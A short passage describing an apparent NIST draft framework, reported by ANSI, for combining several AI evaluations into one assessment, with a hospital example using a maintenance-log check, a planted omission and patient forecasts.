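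ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for combining several tests into one assessment that suits an organisation's aims. A hospital could use it to combine a check against its maintenance log, a planted omission and a set of forecasts for its own patients.
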